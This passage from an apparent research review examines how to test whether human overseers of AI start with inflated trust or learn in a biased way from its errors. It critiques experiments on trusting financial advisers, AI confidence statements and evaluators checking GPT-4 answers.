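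If there are enough overseers, the tester can show half of them the good phase first and the other half the bad phase first. As in the earlier example of three successes and three failures, a difference between the two groups would point to confirmation bias or forgetting, not positivity bias. Confirmation bias and forgetting have opposite effects, so an overseer with both may show no effect of order. The tester therefore also needs the measurements taken during the phases.

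### Assigning starting beliefs at random

Overseers who arrive with high expectations may differ from their sceptical colleagues in other ways, including how they learn. A tester who compares the two groups can't tell whether the expectations or these other differences caused the result. To avoid this problem, the tester can randomly assign overseers to two groups and give each group different information about the AI, for example through star ratings. The tester then asks both groups how well they expect the AI to perform, to check that the information changed their expectations.

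Suppose this gives one group a starting belief of 8 and 2 and the other 2 and 8. Both groups then see 50 outputs, half of them wrong.

| How both groups learn | High group expects | Low group expects |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outcomes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fairly | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Counting failures at half weight | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The gap between the groups comes from their starting beliefs, and it shrinks from 60 points to about 10 under either kind of learning. Positivity bias instead makes the average too high, here 0.63 rather than 0.50. A gap that stays wide after many outcomes suggests either confirmation bias or very strong starting beliefs, and the questions about ten imagined outcomes in a row can help tell them apart.

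The information can be true. An employer could tell one group how the AI did on easy tasks and the other how it did on hard ones, then explain the difference at the end.

### Comparing explanations

The tester then fits at least four models to the data and compares how well they explain people's beliefs. Four are needed because the starting belief can be fixed or free to vary from person to person, and the weights for successes and failures can be equal or free to differ. Ni and colleagues compared these four combinations. If the model with free starting beliefs and equal weights does as well as the model that frees both the starting beliefs and the weights, the data give no reason to suspect biased learning.

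A model with more settings nearly always fits the data it was built on more closely, so fit alone is a poor way to choose between models. The tester can use a score that penalises extra settings. A more direct method is to fit each model to part of the record, such as two of the three accuracy levels, and see how well it predicts the rest.

The comparison covers only the models the tester includes. *Learning From Success or Failure* (Harada, 2020) analysed the choices of 113 students in a card game with gains and losses. Harada found a positivity bias when using a model with constant learning rates, even when the model allowed for a tendency to repeat choices. The bias disappeared when the rates could grow after surprising results. Neither model fit every student best, so it remains unclear how many students were biased. For overseers, the tester should add versions with forgetting and with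 conservatism to the basic four, since both can resemble biased learning over part of a test.

### Testing the analysis on simulated overseers

Even the best model in a comparison may give meaningless numbers if the test is too short or its questions are too crude. *Parameter recovery* checks for this. The tester simulates a few hundred overseers with known starting beliefs and known weights for successes and failures, and runs them through exactly the sequence that real people will see. Their answers should include the rounding and carelessness of real ones. The tester then fits the model to these answers and compares its estimates of the beliefs and weights with the true values.

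If simulated people like A are classified as people like B, the test needs more outcomes or better questions. For their own model, Zhou and colleagues report correlations between true and recovered values of 0.84 for the general expectation, 0.66 for how stable people thought the payouts were, and only 0.47 for how consistently they chose. An estimate of the general expectation could support a rough statement about an individual, but an estimate of choice consistency could not. Even a high correlation isn't enough, because a method that halves everyone's failure weight would still put people in the right order. Ni and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where people kept nearly the same rank on each learning rate whether or not the model fixed the starting expectation, but the comparison between the two rates changed. The tester should run this check on simulated people before recruiting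 anyone, since the settings are recovered poorly from sequences of ten outcomes, which some experiments with AI have used.

Good recovery shows that the test could measure a bias if people learn as the model assumes. People may learn in some other way, and a bias setting can then absorb the difference. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, used a further check called *cross-fitting*. Their participants chose between two options and heard the results from sources that told the truth always, three-quarters of the time or half the time. To find out which features of people's learning departed from Bayes' rule, the researchers

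1. fitted a Bayesian model to each person's choices,
2. used the fitted model to simulate how that person would have chosen as a Bayesian learner,
3. fitted a second model, with settings for bias, to the simulated choices,
4. fitted the second model to the person's real choices and compared the two results.

Any bias in the simulated choices must come from the task or the analysis, because Bayesian learners made those choices. A real overseer's choices are evidence of biased learning only if they show more bias than the simulated ones. For example, if a simulated fair overseer seems to give failures a weight of 0.8, a real overseer who scores 0.8 has shown no bias.

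Cross-fitting protects only against the alternatives that the tester simulates. A reviewer of *Disinformation elicits learning biases* pointed out that people who merely repeat their choices would also seem to have a stronger positivity bias when the source was less credible. The researchers had also simulated such people and found the same pattern in a weaker form, so they toned down their claim. The reviewer suggested including trials that give feedback without a choice to test this explanation, which is another reason to use such trials with overseers.

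### A minimum version for a workplace

An employer can run a simpler version with a spreadsheet. The test needs 60 real outputs from one kind of task, already marked right or wrong, with 15 right in the first 30 and 27 right in the last 30. Each output should come with its mark, so that the test measures learning and doesn't depend on skill at finding errors.

Before the overseers see any outputs, they say how many of the next 100 they expect to be right and answer the two questions about ten imagined outcomes. These answers give the starting counts *a* and *b*. The overseers then go through the outputs without approving or rejecting anything, and after every ten they again say how many of the next 100 they expect to be right. If an overseer expects accuracy *m* after *s* successes and *f* failures, the weight they seem to give each failure is

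*w* = [(*a* + *s*) × (1 − *m*)/*m* − *b*] / *f*.

For an overseer who starts at 8 and 2 and expects 0.71 after the first 30 outputs, this is (23 × 0.29/0.71 − 2)/15, or about 0.5.

The employer should calculate *w* after 30 outputs and again after 60. It will be close to 1 both times for a fair overseer and close to 0.5 both times for one who counts failures at half weight. For the conservative overseer in the earlier example, it goes from about 0.7 to 1, and for the error-driven learner, from about 1 to 0.5. An overseer whose *w* is near 1 both times, but whose first answer was well above the AI's real accuracy on the task, has an inflated starting belief and learns normally. One with a low *w* both times and an accurate first answer has an accurate starting belief but biased learning. Some overseers will have both faults.

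Small differences in *w* mean little. If A had said 0.60 instead of 0.55 after 50 outcomes, *w* would have dropped from 1 to 0.8. To see how much rounding matters, the employer can run the simplest form of parameter recovery: calculate the answers a fair overseer would give to the same 60 outputs, round them to the nearest 5%, and put them through the formula. A second session with another kind of task will show whether a low *w* was a fluke.

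Afterwards, the employer should tell everyone how accurate the AI is in normal work, because the 60 selected outputs may have given them a false impression. This version of the test can't separate positivity bias from confirmation bias unless some overseers start with a low opinion of the AI.

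## A complete example with inaccurate financial advisers

Leong and Zaki wanted to know why people keep listening to experts who do no better than chance. They separated starting beliefs from learning, changed the starting beliefs to see whether overestimation went away, and then tested a remedy. Their advisers were fictional men introduced as financial advisers, so not all of the results apply to AI.

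### Betting before the advice appears

In the first experiment, 27 people from around Stanford University took part, and the researchers left out one who had missed too many trials. Participants first practised predicting whether a made-up stock would rise or fall. They then watched three advisers make predictions about a second stock. One was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%, but participants saw only a photograph of each man and had to work out for themselves how good he was. Each trial had three steps:

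1. The participant saw which adviser was about to make a prediction.
2. The participant bet 10 points (worth 10 cents) that he would be right, or that he would be wrong.
3. The participant saw his prediction, and then what the stock did.

There were 36 trials with each adviser, in mixed order.

Participants bet on or against an adviser before hearing his prediction, so they could base the bet only on how often they thought he was right. If they had already heard him say "up", those who expected the stock to rise might have bet on him because they agreed with him, whatever they thought of his record. A correct bet against an adviser also paid as much as a correct bet on him, so participants had no reason to want him to succeed.

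In the last phase, participants predicted a third stock themselves after hearing one adviser's recommendation. They did this 72 times with each adviser.

### An adviser who was only guessing

Participants bet on the 75% adviser in 84% of trials, on the 50% adviser in 67% and on the 25% adviser in 23%. These betting rates don't show how accurate participants thought each adviser was, since someone who thought an adviser was right 51% of the time would earn most by betting on him every time. But when the researchers asked for accuracy estimates at the end, participants still overrated the 50% adviser, at 58%. In the last phase they followed his advice in 68% of trials. This cost them money, because his advice was no better than chance, while the stock's recent movements partly predicted its next one.

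Leong and Zaki then fitted two models to the bets. Both had the same three settings: the two starting counts and a number for how closely a person's bets followed their beliefs. One model learned by Bayes' rule and the other by the confirmation-bias rule described earlier, which discounts outcomes that contradict the current opinion. Neither model was more flexible, so a better fit had to come from the learning rule.

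The starting belief averaged 0.62 in the confirmation-bias model and about 0.6 in the Bayesian one. The three advisers were right half the time on average, so this belief was inflated under either learning rule. It was also weak, because the fitted counts averaged about 3.2 successes and 2.0 failures, as if participants had already seen five predictions. This figure is rough, and the fitting method favoured moderate counts.

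A fair learner would soon lose such a weak belief. After 36 predictions by the guessing adviser, half of them right, the expected accuracy would fall to 0.52. In the researchers' simulations, Bayesian learners were betting for and against him equally often after 20 trials, while learners with confirmation bias kept favouring him. If we start from the fitted belief and ignore forgetting, Bayes' rule gives an expected accuracy of 0.59 after just one success and one error. The confirmation-bias rule gives 0.63 if the success came first and 0.62 if the error did, so the belief hardly changes.

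The confirmation-bias model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than the Bayesian model did, but the improvement was modest. On average, the confirmation-bias model gave a participant's actual bet a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the Bayesian model and 0.50 for a coin toss.

### Two equally bad advisers with different ratings

The second experiment changed the starting beliefs directly. Thirty people met four advisers, each with a star rating that supposedly reflected his past performance, and had to memorise the ratings before betting.

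| Rating | Real accuracy | Fitted starting belief | Bets on the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stars | 75% | 0.72 | 90% |
| 3 stars | 50% | 0.69 | 76% |
| 2 stars | 50% | 0.45 | 42% |
| 1 star | 25% | 0.43 | 20% |

The 3-star and 2-star advisers were both guessing, so only the ratings can explain why, in the last phase, participants followed the 3-star adviser's advice in 74% of trials and the 2-star adviser's in 48%. The confirmation-bias model fitted 27 of the 30 participants better.

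At the end, participants put the 3-star adviser at 57% and the 2-star adviser at 50%, so a gap of 24 points in the fitted starting beliefs had shrunk to 7. Participants had therefore learned a good deal, but fair learners with the same starting beliefs would have narrowed the gap to about 3 points after the 56 predictions that participants saw from each adviser. The remaining gap looks larger in the bets than it was, partly because the bets include the early trials and partly because a small difference in belief near 50% makes a larger difference to how people bet.

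Leong and Zaki take the 2-star result as evidence that people who start with well-calibrated beliefs stay fairly accurate. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they go further and say participants received accurate expectations about each adviser. But nobody told participants that the 2-star adviser was right half the time; the rating just happened to produce a belief close to that. An average near 50% can also result from some people overrating him and others underrating him, which is what confirmation bias should produce when people start out neutral.

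### Passing ratings on to the next group

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 14 of them. This first group did a shorter version of the task, with 20 bets per adviser and no initial ratings. They bet on the guessing adviser in 58% of trials, and the confirmation-bias model again fitted better, so the main results of the first experiment held up in a larger and more varied sample. Afterwards, they rated the three advisers from one to five stars. The averages were 3.95 for the 75% adviser, 2.97 for the 50% adviser and 1.98 for the 25% adviser.

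A second group of 100 people saw these averages before they began. The researchers excluded 8 of them. The other 92 bet on the guessing adviser in 65% of trials, and their fitted starting belief about him was 0.63. Leong and Zaki conclude that the ratings passed the first group's optimism on to the second and increased it.

The results only partly support this. A rating of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, which seems fair for an adviser who is right half the time. The optimism may have come from how the second group read that rating, since three stars had led people in the second experiment to expect 0.69. Or the ratings may just have failed to correct an existing optimism, since the starting belief of 0.63 is almost the same as the 0.62 in the first experiment, without any ratings. The second group's own ratings were slightly lower for all three advisers, at 3.88, 2.68 and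 1.65, so a third group that saw them might well have been less optimistic.

The experiment shows that star ratings are a poor way to correct an inflated belief, because readers have to guess what accuracy a star stands for. Leong and Zaki recommend publishing advisers' measured accuracy instead.

### Whether lasting overestimation needs both faults

Leong and Zaki argue that people will go on overestimating an adviser only if they start with too high an estimate and also have confirmation bias. If they start too high but learn without bias, experience brings their estimate down to the correct level. If they have confirmation bias but start out neutral, some will come to overrate the adviser and others to underrate him, and their errors will cancel out on average.

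The first half of the argument is sound, although a strong starting belief can take hundreds of outcomes to fade. The second half holds for confirmation bias when the adviser is guessing. It is less reliable when the adviser is right 60% of the time, because the rule exaggerates even a correct belief about that adviser.

The claim that both faults are necessary fails completely for positivity bias. Overseer B in the earlier example started with a correct belief about an AI that was right half the time, but she counted failures at half weight and so came to expect 0.67. An employer who accepts the claim could see an overseer still overrating an AI after a year and conclude that she must have started with too much trust. The employer would then spend money correcting the starting beliefs of new recruits who learn just as badly.

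So it matters which bias the participants had. Leong and Zaki also tried three simpler models, but they don't report one that gives successes and failures different fixed weights. We can roughly check such a model against the final estimates from the first experiment. If participants had a positivity bias and counted each failure at 0.7 of its proper weight, their beliefs should have settled at the values in the last column.

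| Adviser's real accuracy | Participants' final estimate | Prediction from positivity bias |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81% | 81% |
| 50% | 58% | 59% |
| 25% | 21% | 32% |

Positivity bias explains the first two estimates very well but is far off on the third, where the plausible range for the participants' average was 14% to 26%. Confirmation bias fits the direction of all three, because people who had come to think badly of the 25% adviser would discount his successes. The result for the 2-star adviser in the second experiment also fits confirmation bias better. The same positivity bias would have led participants to put him at about 57%, but they put him at 50%.

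These participants probably did have confirmation bias, then, and Leong and Zaki's argument roughly holds for them. The check isn't conclusive, since people who rate several advisers side by side may exaggerate the differences between them. But it shows why including an adviser who is usually wrong is useful, since nobody could have told the two biases apart with only the first two advisers.

### How much depends on the models

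In the confirmation-bias rule, the discount depends only on the current belief, so the rule assigns the same bias to any two people with the same belief. The comparison can show whether this amount of bias describes someone's bets better than no bias, but not whether one person is twice as biased as another, which an employer would want to know before paying for training.

The estimates also depend on how the researchers turned bets into beliefs. They assumed that someone who thinks an adviser is right half the time will bet on him half the time. A person who simply prefers betting on people to betting against them would therefore look like an optimist. With the average settings from the first experiment, someone who believed the adviser was right 50% of the time but bet on him in 60% of trials would seem to believe he was right 55% of the time. This preference can't be the main explanation,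 however, because participants in the second experiment bet on the 2-star adviser only 42% of the time.

A more serious worry is that the betting rule makes no allowance for perseveration, the habit of repeating earlier choices, which can look like discounting an adviser's errors. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* examines the same problem in ten published experiments on choosing between options that pay out at different rates. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated people who learned without bias but tended to repeat their choices, then analysed the simulated choices with a model that allowed for repetition. They still found a false bias in nearly all ten experiments when they used the original studies' fitting method. A better method reduced the false bias, but in one design it took about 7,000 trials to disappear, and these experiments usually have 200 to 400. After the researchers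 corrected for the false bias, five of the ten experiments still showed a significant difference between the two learning rates.

Those were different tasks with a different learning rule, so they don't refute Leong and Zaki. But they make the final estimates more important than the model comparison, because the estimates involve no betting rule. Participants estimated the guessing adviser's accuracy at 58% after seeing 108 of his predictions, when a fair learner would have been within a percentage point of 50%.

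Leong and Zaki based their task on an experiment that Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) reported in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, in which 25 people bet on others' predictions about a financial asset. In the best-fitting model, participants revised their opinion of a predictor twice on each trial, first when they saw whether he agreed with their own view of the asset and again when they saw whether he was right. Leong and Zaki's two models include only the second revision. When participants bet before the advice appears, agreement on that trial can't affect the bet, but agreement on earlier trials may already have changed their opinion of the predictor.

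### A larger study with unclear advice

Leong and Zaki's participants always learned immediately whether an adviser had been right. The researchers expect confirmation bias to be stronger when feedback is late or hard to interpret, because people can then explain errors away more easily. The study by Agnew and colleagues is relevant to this prediction and is the closest thing to an independent test of the idea that inflated initial trust and biased learning work together.

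In one experiment, 2,003 Australians watched videos of two financial advisers who gave conflicting advice on four topics. Each adviser was right on two topics and wrong on the other two. Participants chose whose advice to follow and learned the correct answers only at the end, so they had to judge the advice from what they already knew. They chose correctly 88% of the time on credit card debt, but only 64% of the time on index fund fees.

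The researchers' model estimates participants' initial probability that an adviser was good, and classifies each participant as a fair or a biased learner. Fair learners ignore advice they can't judge, while biased learners count it as good if they already think the adviser is good, and as bad otherwise. The researchers assumed that a good adviser gives good advice three times as often as a bad one, so each piece of advice that participants count as good triples their odds that the adviser is good. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5 to 1. If they then get four pieces of advice they can't judge, a biased learner's odds rise to 1.5 × 3⁴, or about 122 to 1 (a probability of 0.99), while a fair learner stays at 0.60. A biased learner who started at 0.40 would be just as sure that the adviser was bad.

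The biased pattern was the better fit for about 63% of participants. Starting beliefs were also high. According to the model, even people who distrusted financial advisers started out at least 75% sure that a given adviser was good. The 63% is a rough estimate, because the model assumes that people either ignore unclear advice or count it in full, and because each participant made only four choices between advisers.

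This kind of confirmation bias could be worse for oversight than the kind Leong and Zaki studied. Their participants gave known errors too little weight. If an overseer can't tell whether a piece of code is correct and assumes it is because the agent usually does well, she will count some of the agent's errors as successes, and those errors will raise her trust.

### What may not carry over to AI

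The inflated starting belief may be partly specific to human experts. Leong and Zaki suggest that the title "financial adviser" implied expertise, and that people tend to judge strangers favourably when they know nothing about them. People's expectations of an AI depend more on its reputation and on their experience with other systems, so we can't infer overseers' starting beliefs from the figure of 0.62.

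People may also learn about an AI differently than they learn about a person. Boorman and colleagues presented some predictors as people, each with a photograph of a face, and others as computer algorithms, each with an abstract pattern. Overall, participants responded to both kinds of predictor's past successes and failures in much the same way. But when they had agreed with a prediction, they gave people more credit than algorithms for being right and less blame for being wrong. If that is still true, overseers may forgive an AI's errors less readily than Leong and Zaki's participants forgave their advisers' errors. This is a weak basis for predicting how overseers will behave, though, because an abstract pattern that predicts prices has little in common with an agent that explains its work in fluent English.

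The advisers were also far less accurate than most AI systems that people oversee. Even the best got a quarter of his predictions wrong, which gave participants plenty of errors to learn from. If an AI is right 99% of the time, an overseer who sees 36 outputs has a 70% chance of seeing no errors. A test that short could measure her starting belief but would reveal almost nothing about how she responds to errors.

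Finally, participants had little knowledge of their own to compare with the advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 people who had formed their own judgements gave too little weight to advice, even when the adviser was more competent than they were. A skilled overseer may therefore think too highly of an AI and still overrule it when it is right.

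## What experiments with AI have found

Experiments on how people judge AI rarely test for both inflated initial trust and biased learning. Many measure only what people expect at the start or only how they respond to outcomes, and some that seem relevant measure neither.

### What people expect before they see any outcomes

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making the 5 too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

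A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair grade. When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points away on average if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had, a difference of 14%. The researchers report the difference mainly as 22%, because their statistical adjustments raise it from 0.20 to 0.30 points. When the grade was too generous, the supposed grader made no significant difference.

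This experiment can only provide evidence about starting beliefs, because each teacher judged one exercise and never learned how the AI did on others. Even that evidence is weak, because nobody asked the teachers how often they expected the AI to be right. A teacher with too high an opinion of the AI should also have accepted its generous grades as well as its harsh ones, and teachers rated it less favourably than the colleague on ability, fairness and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because some of them considered the AI able and responsible, but the teachers gave those ratings after choosing a grade and may have been justifying their choice. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. If so, the teachers formed that opinion of the AI when they saw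 the grade, not before the experiment.

According to Monash Business School, the teachers who challenged harsh AI grades least were the younger ones, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports a similar result, this time about starting beliefs. For each extra point people scored on an AI literacy questionnaire, they expected the AI's accuracy to be 2.3 percentage points higher, after allowing for their general trust in automation. This doesn't prove that knowing about AI inflates people's beliefs, because the researchers had scripted the AI's answers and knowledge of real systems was little help in guessing its accuracy.

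The same experiment measured how far beliefs carry over between tasks. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 85% accurate would therefore start the grammar task about 12 points higher than someone who finishes believing it is 45% accurate, although the AI gets only 30% of the grammar items right. Once the researchers accounted for what a participant believed at the end of a task, the AI's real accuracy on that task did not help predict where the participant would start the next.

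The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict because someone who doesn't know how the tasks are related can reasonably take success at one as a sign of general quality.

Warnings affect what people notice, but may have little effect on the error rate they estimate. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Among those who had noticed errors, the warned group estimated an error rate of 24.4% and the other group 20.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups gave these estimates after the task, so the estimates reflect both what people expected and what they saw.

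Starting beliefs about AI are not always too high. At the end of the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 67% or 68%, when it was actually 76%. Half of them had read the true figure in their instructions.

### Why most reported beliefs did not move

The multi-task experiment also gives the most direct evidence on updating. After each of the ten items in a task, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then said how likely it was to get the next one right. The slope of their updating against the Bayesian benchmark was 0.52 among people whose answers about imagined outcomes were coherent, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers included more of the people whose answers were not.

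A slope of about a half suggests conservatism, unless people's starting beliefs were stronger than their answers implied. Ten outcomes are too few to correct a badly inflated belief. Someone who starts the grammar task at 0.70 with a strength of 10, and then sees 3 successes and 7 failures, should end at 10/20, or 0.50. Someone who updates half as much ends at 0.60. Both still greatly overrate an AI that is right 30% of the time. The second person's estimate is 0.30 too high, and two-thirds of that error would remain even if they had learned perfectly.

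Biswas and colleagues later found that the average slope combines two very different kinds of response. The reported belief did not change after 67.3% of the 7,200 outcomes, and it changed by less than five points after 76.4%. The slope rises steadily as the unchanged reports are left out.

| Reports included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All reports with a usable benchmark | 0.49 |
| Without the tasks where "no change" described a person best | 0.68 |
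| Only tasks where a person changed their report at least twice | 0.72 |
| Only the reports that changed | 0.95 |

Biswas and colleagues warn that the last row leaves out every occasion when someone should have changed their report and didn't. The row therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention.

Some of the unchanged reports may be harmless. Suppose three failures in a row should each lower an overseer's belief by 3 points. She leaves the slider alone after the first two, then lowers it by 9 points after the third. An analysis of single outcomes would show her ignoring two failures and overreacting to one, although her total change is correct. The tester should also compare her beliefs at the start and end to see whether learning was lost or only delayed.

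That comparison shows that some learning was lost. Some participants never changed their report in all 30 trials. They started about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, like everyone else, and the outcomes they saw were just as surprising. By the end of a task, the other participants had reduced their average error to 21 points, while those who never changed their report were still off by 30. They may have held firm opinions or not bothered to move the slider. General trust in automation, AI literacy and self-confidence did not predict whose reports would stay the same during a task.

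People changed their reports slightly more often after failures. The odds of a change were 12% lower after a success than after an equally surprising failure. If a third of reports changed after a failure, for example, about 31% would change after a comparable success. People with a high opinion of the AI also changed their reports less often. They may have discounted its failures, but they may instead have held their beliefs more firmly or had little room to move up the scale after a success.

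The researchers then looked for the rule that best described each person's ten reports on a task. They had 656 usable records and compared 13 models that could generate a whole sequence of reports. They also simulated 25 records under each rule and checked how often the analysis identified the rule used to simulate the record.

| Rule | Real records it described best | Simulated records identified correctly |
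|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.5% | 60% |
| Different learning rates for successes and failures | 26.1% | 40% |
| No change until the evidence passes a threshold | 5.0% | 48% |
| Confirmation bias | 4.9% | Not reported |
| Bayesian counting | 0.9% | Not reported |

Even for the rule it recovered best, the analysis got 10 of 25 simulated people wrong. For four other rules, it identified between 4% and 16% correctly. The labels therefore can't be used to diagnose individuals, and the small share for confirmation bias is poor evidence that this bias is rare. The method also penalises rules with adjustable settings, which favours "no change" in such short records. The second row is ambiguous too, because a person whose learning rates differ may be giving more weight to either failures or successes.

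Participants' beliefs about the AI mattered when they chose, on each item, whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. A belief 20 points higher multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by about 1.5 at the same level of self-confidence, while 20 points more self-confidence multiplied those odds by about 0.7 at the same level of belief. Correcting an inflated belief should therefore reduce reliance on the AI, though probably less in people who doubt their own ability.

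### Learning from an AI that states its confidence

Many AI systems give a confidence level with their answers, which gives people a second thing to learn. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI gave an answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then found out whether it was, and repeated this 50 times.

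The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of an AI that were all right half the time but stated their confidence differently. The overconfident version typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. The underconfident version stated about 50% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. An answer given with 50% confidence was therefore nearly always wrong if it came from the overconfident version and right if it came from the underconfident one.

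Li and Steyvers modelled the accuracy *v* that a person expects when the AI states confidence *c* as

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The number *w* is how much the person responds to the stated confidence, and *b* is baseline trust. When the AI's stated confidence is 50%, the last term is zero, so *b* alone sets the expected accuracy. Participants started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. This starting belief was far too high for the overconfident AI and far too low for the underconfident one. The researchers inferred it from participants' judgements rather than asking for it, so a preference for answering "correct" could have raised the estimate.

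After each outcome, *b* moves by a learning rate times the difference between the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for an error) and *v*.

| Version of the AI | Learning rate after an error | Learning rate after a success | Expected accuracy at a stated 50%, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.46 | 0.29 | 65% to 13% |
| Underconfident | 0.14 | 0.51 | 64% to 92% |

People gave errors more weight than successes when the AI was overconfident, and did the reverse when it was underconfident. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so the reversal can't come from one group being more suspicious to begin with. A negativity bias toward all AI would have made errors count for more with both versions. People seem instead to have given more weight to whichever outcome was more informative about the AI they were using.

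Surprise also explains more of the reaction to errors than the learning rates do. For example, when the overconfident AI claims 50%, someone with a *b* of 0.62 and a *w* of 0.6 expects 65% accuracy. If the AI is wrong, *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.65, or 0.30. When it claims 88%, the same person expects 86% accuracy, so if it is right, *b* rises by only 0.29 × 0.14, or 0.04. The error moves baseline trust about seven times as far as the correct answer does, and would still move it more than four times as far if the learning rates were equal.

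Another group was given an AI that was right more often when it claimed low confidence than when it claimed high confidence. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed and those who succeeded started with similar assumptions about what high confidence meant, but the successful ones revised their assumption about 30 times as fast after errors. This looks like poor updating alone, although the researchers sorted people by how well they had learned, so some difference in fitted learning rates was bound to appear.

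### Fast and slow reactions to failure

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. Each student rated the aid's reliability up to 160 times, which gave much longer records than the multi-task experiment. The aid's accuracy changed without warning during the task, for example from 95% to 55%.

The rule that fitted best overall was a version of error-driven learning with two running estimates, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average gap needed for a switch was 0.31. Someone with those settings who starts at 0.80 would respond to two errors and a success like this:

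| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Error | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Error | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Success | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The first error barely lowers the person's trust, the second destroys it, and a single success restores it. An observer could say this person was complacent after the first error and overreacting after the second. If an AI's errors are rare and spread out, as they are in most oversight, the fast estimate seldom takes over and the overseer's belief changes slowly.

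These experiments bear on updating, but they can't settle whether failures count for more than successes, because none of the eight models weighted the two differently. People also differed a great deal. For 83% of the participants, one of the models was clearly the best. Among these participants, "no updating" was best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, and plain Bayesian counting was best for 9% at most. The slider reset to 50% before every report, so people couldn't repeat their last answer by leaving it alone, but some still showed no sign of learning.

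The fitted starting beliefs are less reliable. In the first experiment, they averaged 0.78 for the group whose aid began at 90% accuracy and 0.58 for the group whose aid began at 60%. Nobody had told either group what to expect, so the groups had no reason to start 20 points apart. The fitted starting beliefs probably include some early learning.

### Beliefs about the case

Some experiments on "belief updating with AI" measure how people revise their judgment of a single case rather than what they learn about the AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, saw the AI's recommendation, and judged again. The researchers recorded how much each person's belief about the photograph changed. Participants moved on to the next photograph without finding out whether the AI was right, so they couldn't learn about the AI from outcomes.

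When people were nearly certain that someone was under 21 and the AI classified that person as "Over 21", their average probability that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they thought "under 21" was only slightly more likely, it rose by about 8 percentage points. These results provide almost no evidence about either inflated initial trust or biased learning.

The AI said "Over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. Under Bayes' rule, its recommendation should therefore multiply the odds by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, if its errors are unrelated to the participant's own. That would raise 2.5% to only about 7%, but 45% to about 69%. The same people therefore moved much too far in one situation and much too little in the other. Neither result shows whether they would lower their opinion of an AI after seeing it fail.

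Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the case. This finding again concerns beliefs about the case rather than about the AI's accuracy. A radiologist might know exactly how accurate an AI is and still combine its prediction badly with her own.

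### Evaluators who grew surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who had to check an AI that knew more than they did. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each answer was, then read the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers described the model as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI and gave a final probability.

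Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

This reasoning can be correct. Suppose research exposes 30% of the AI's errors and never casts doubt on a correct answer. Someone who starts out 75% confident that an answer is correct and finds no error should become 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%, confident. But confidence would fall to zero for 30% of the wrong answers, so average confidence in wrong answers would drop from 75% to 57%. A fair evaluator with a realistic view of their own research should therefore become less confident in wrong answers on average, but these participants became more confident.

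Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, but participants may instead have overrated their own research. Suppose they thought it would expose 80% of errors when it really exposed 10%. Finding nothing would then raise their confidence to 94%, and their average confidence in wrong answers would rise to 84%, even if they weighed the results fairly. Such overrating seems plausible for people with no training in surgery or evidence law. The AI's wrong answers also covered only twelve questions, some of which may have been unusually hard to check.

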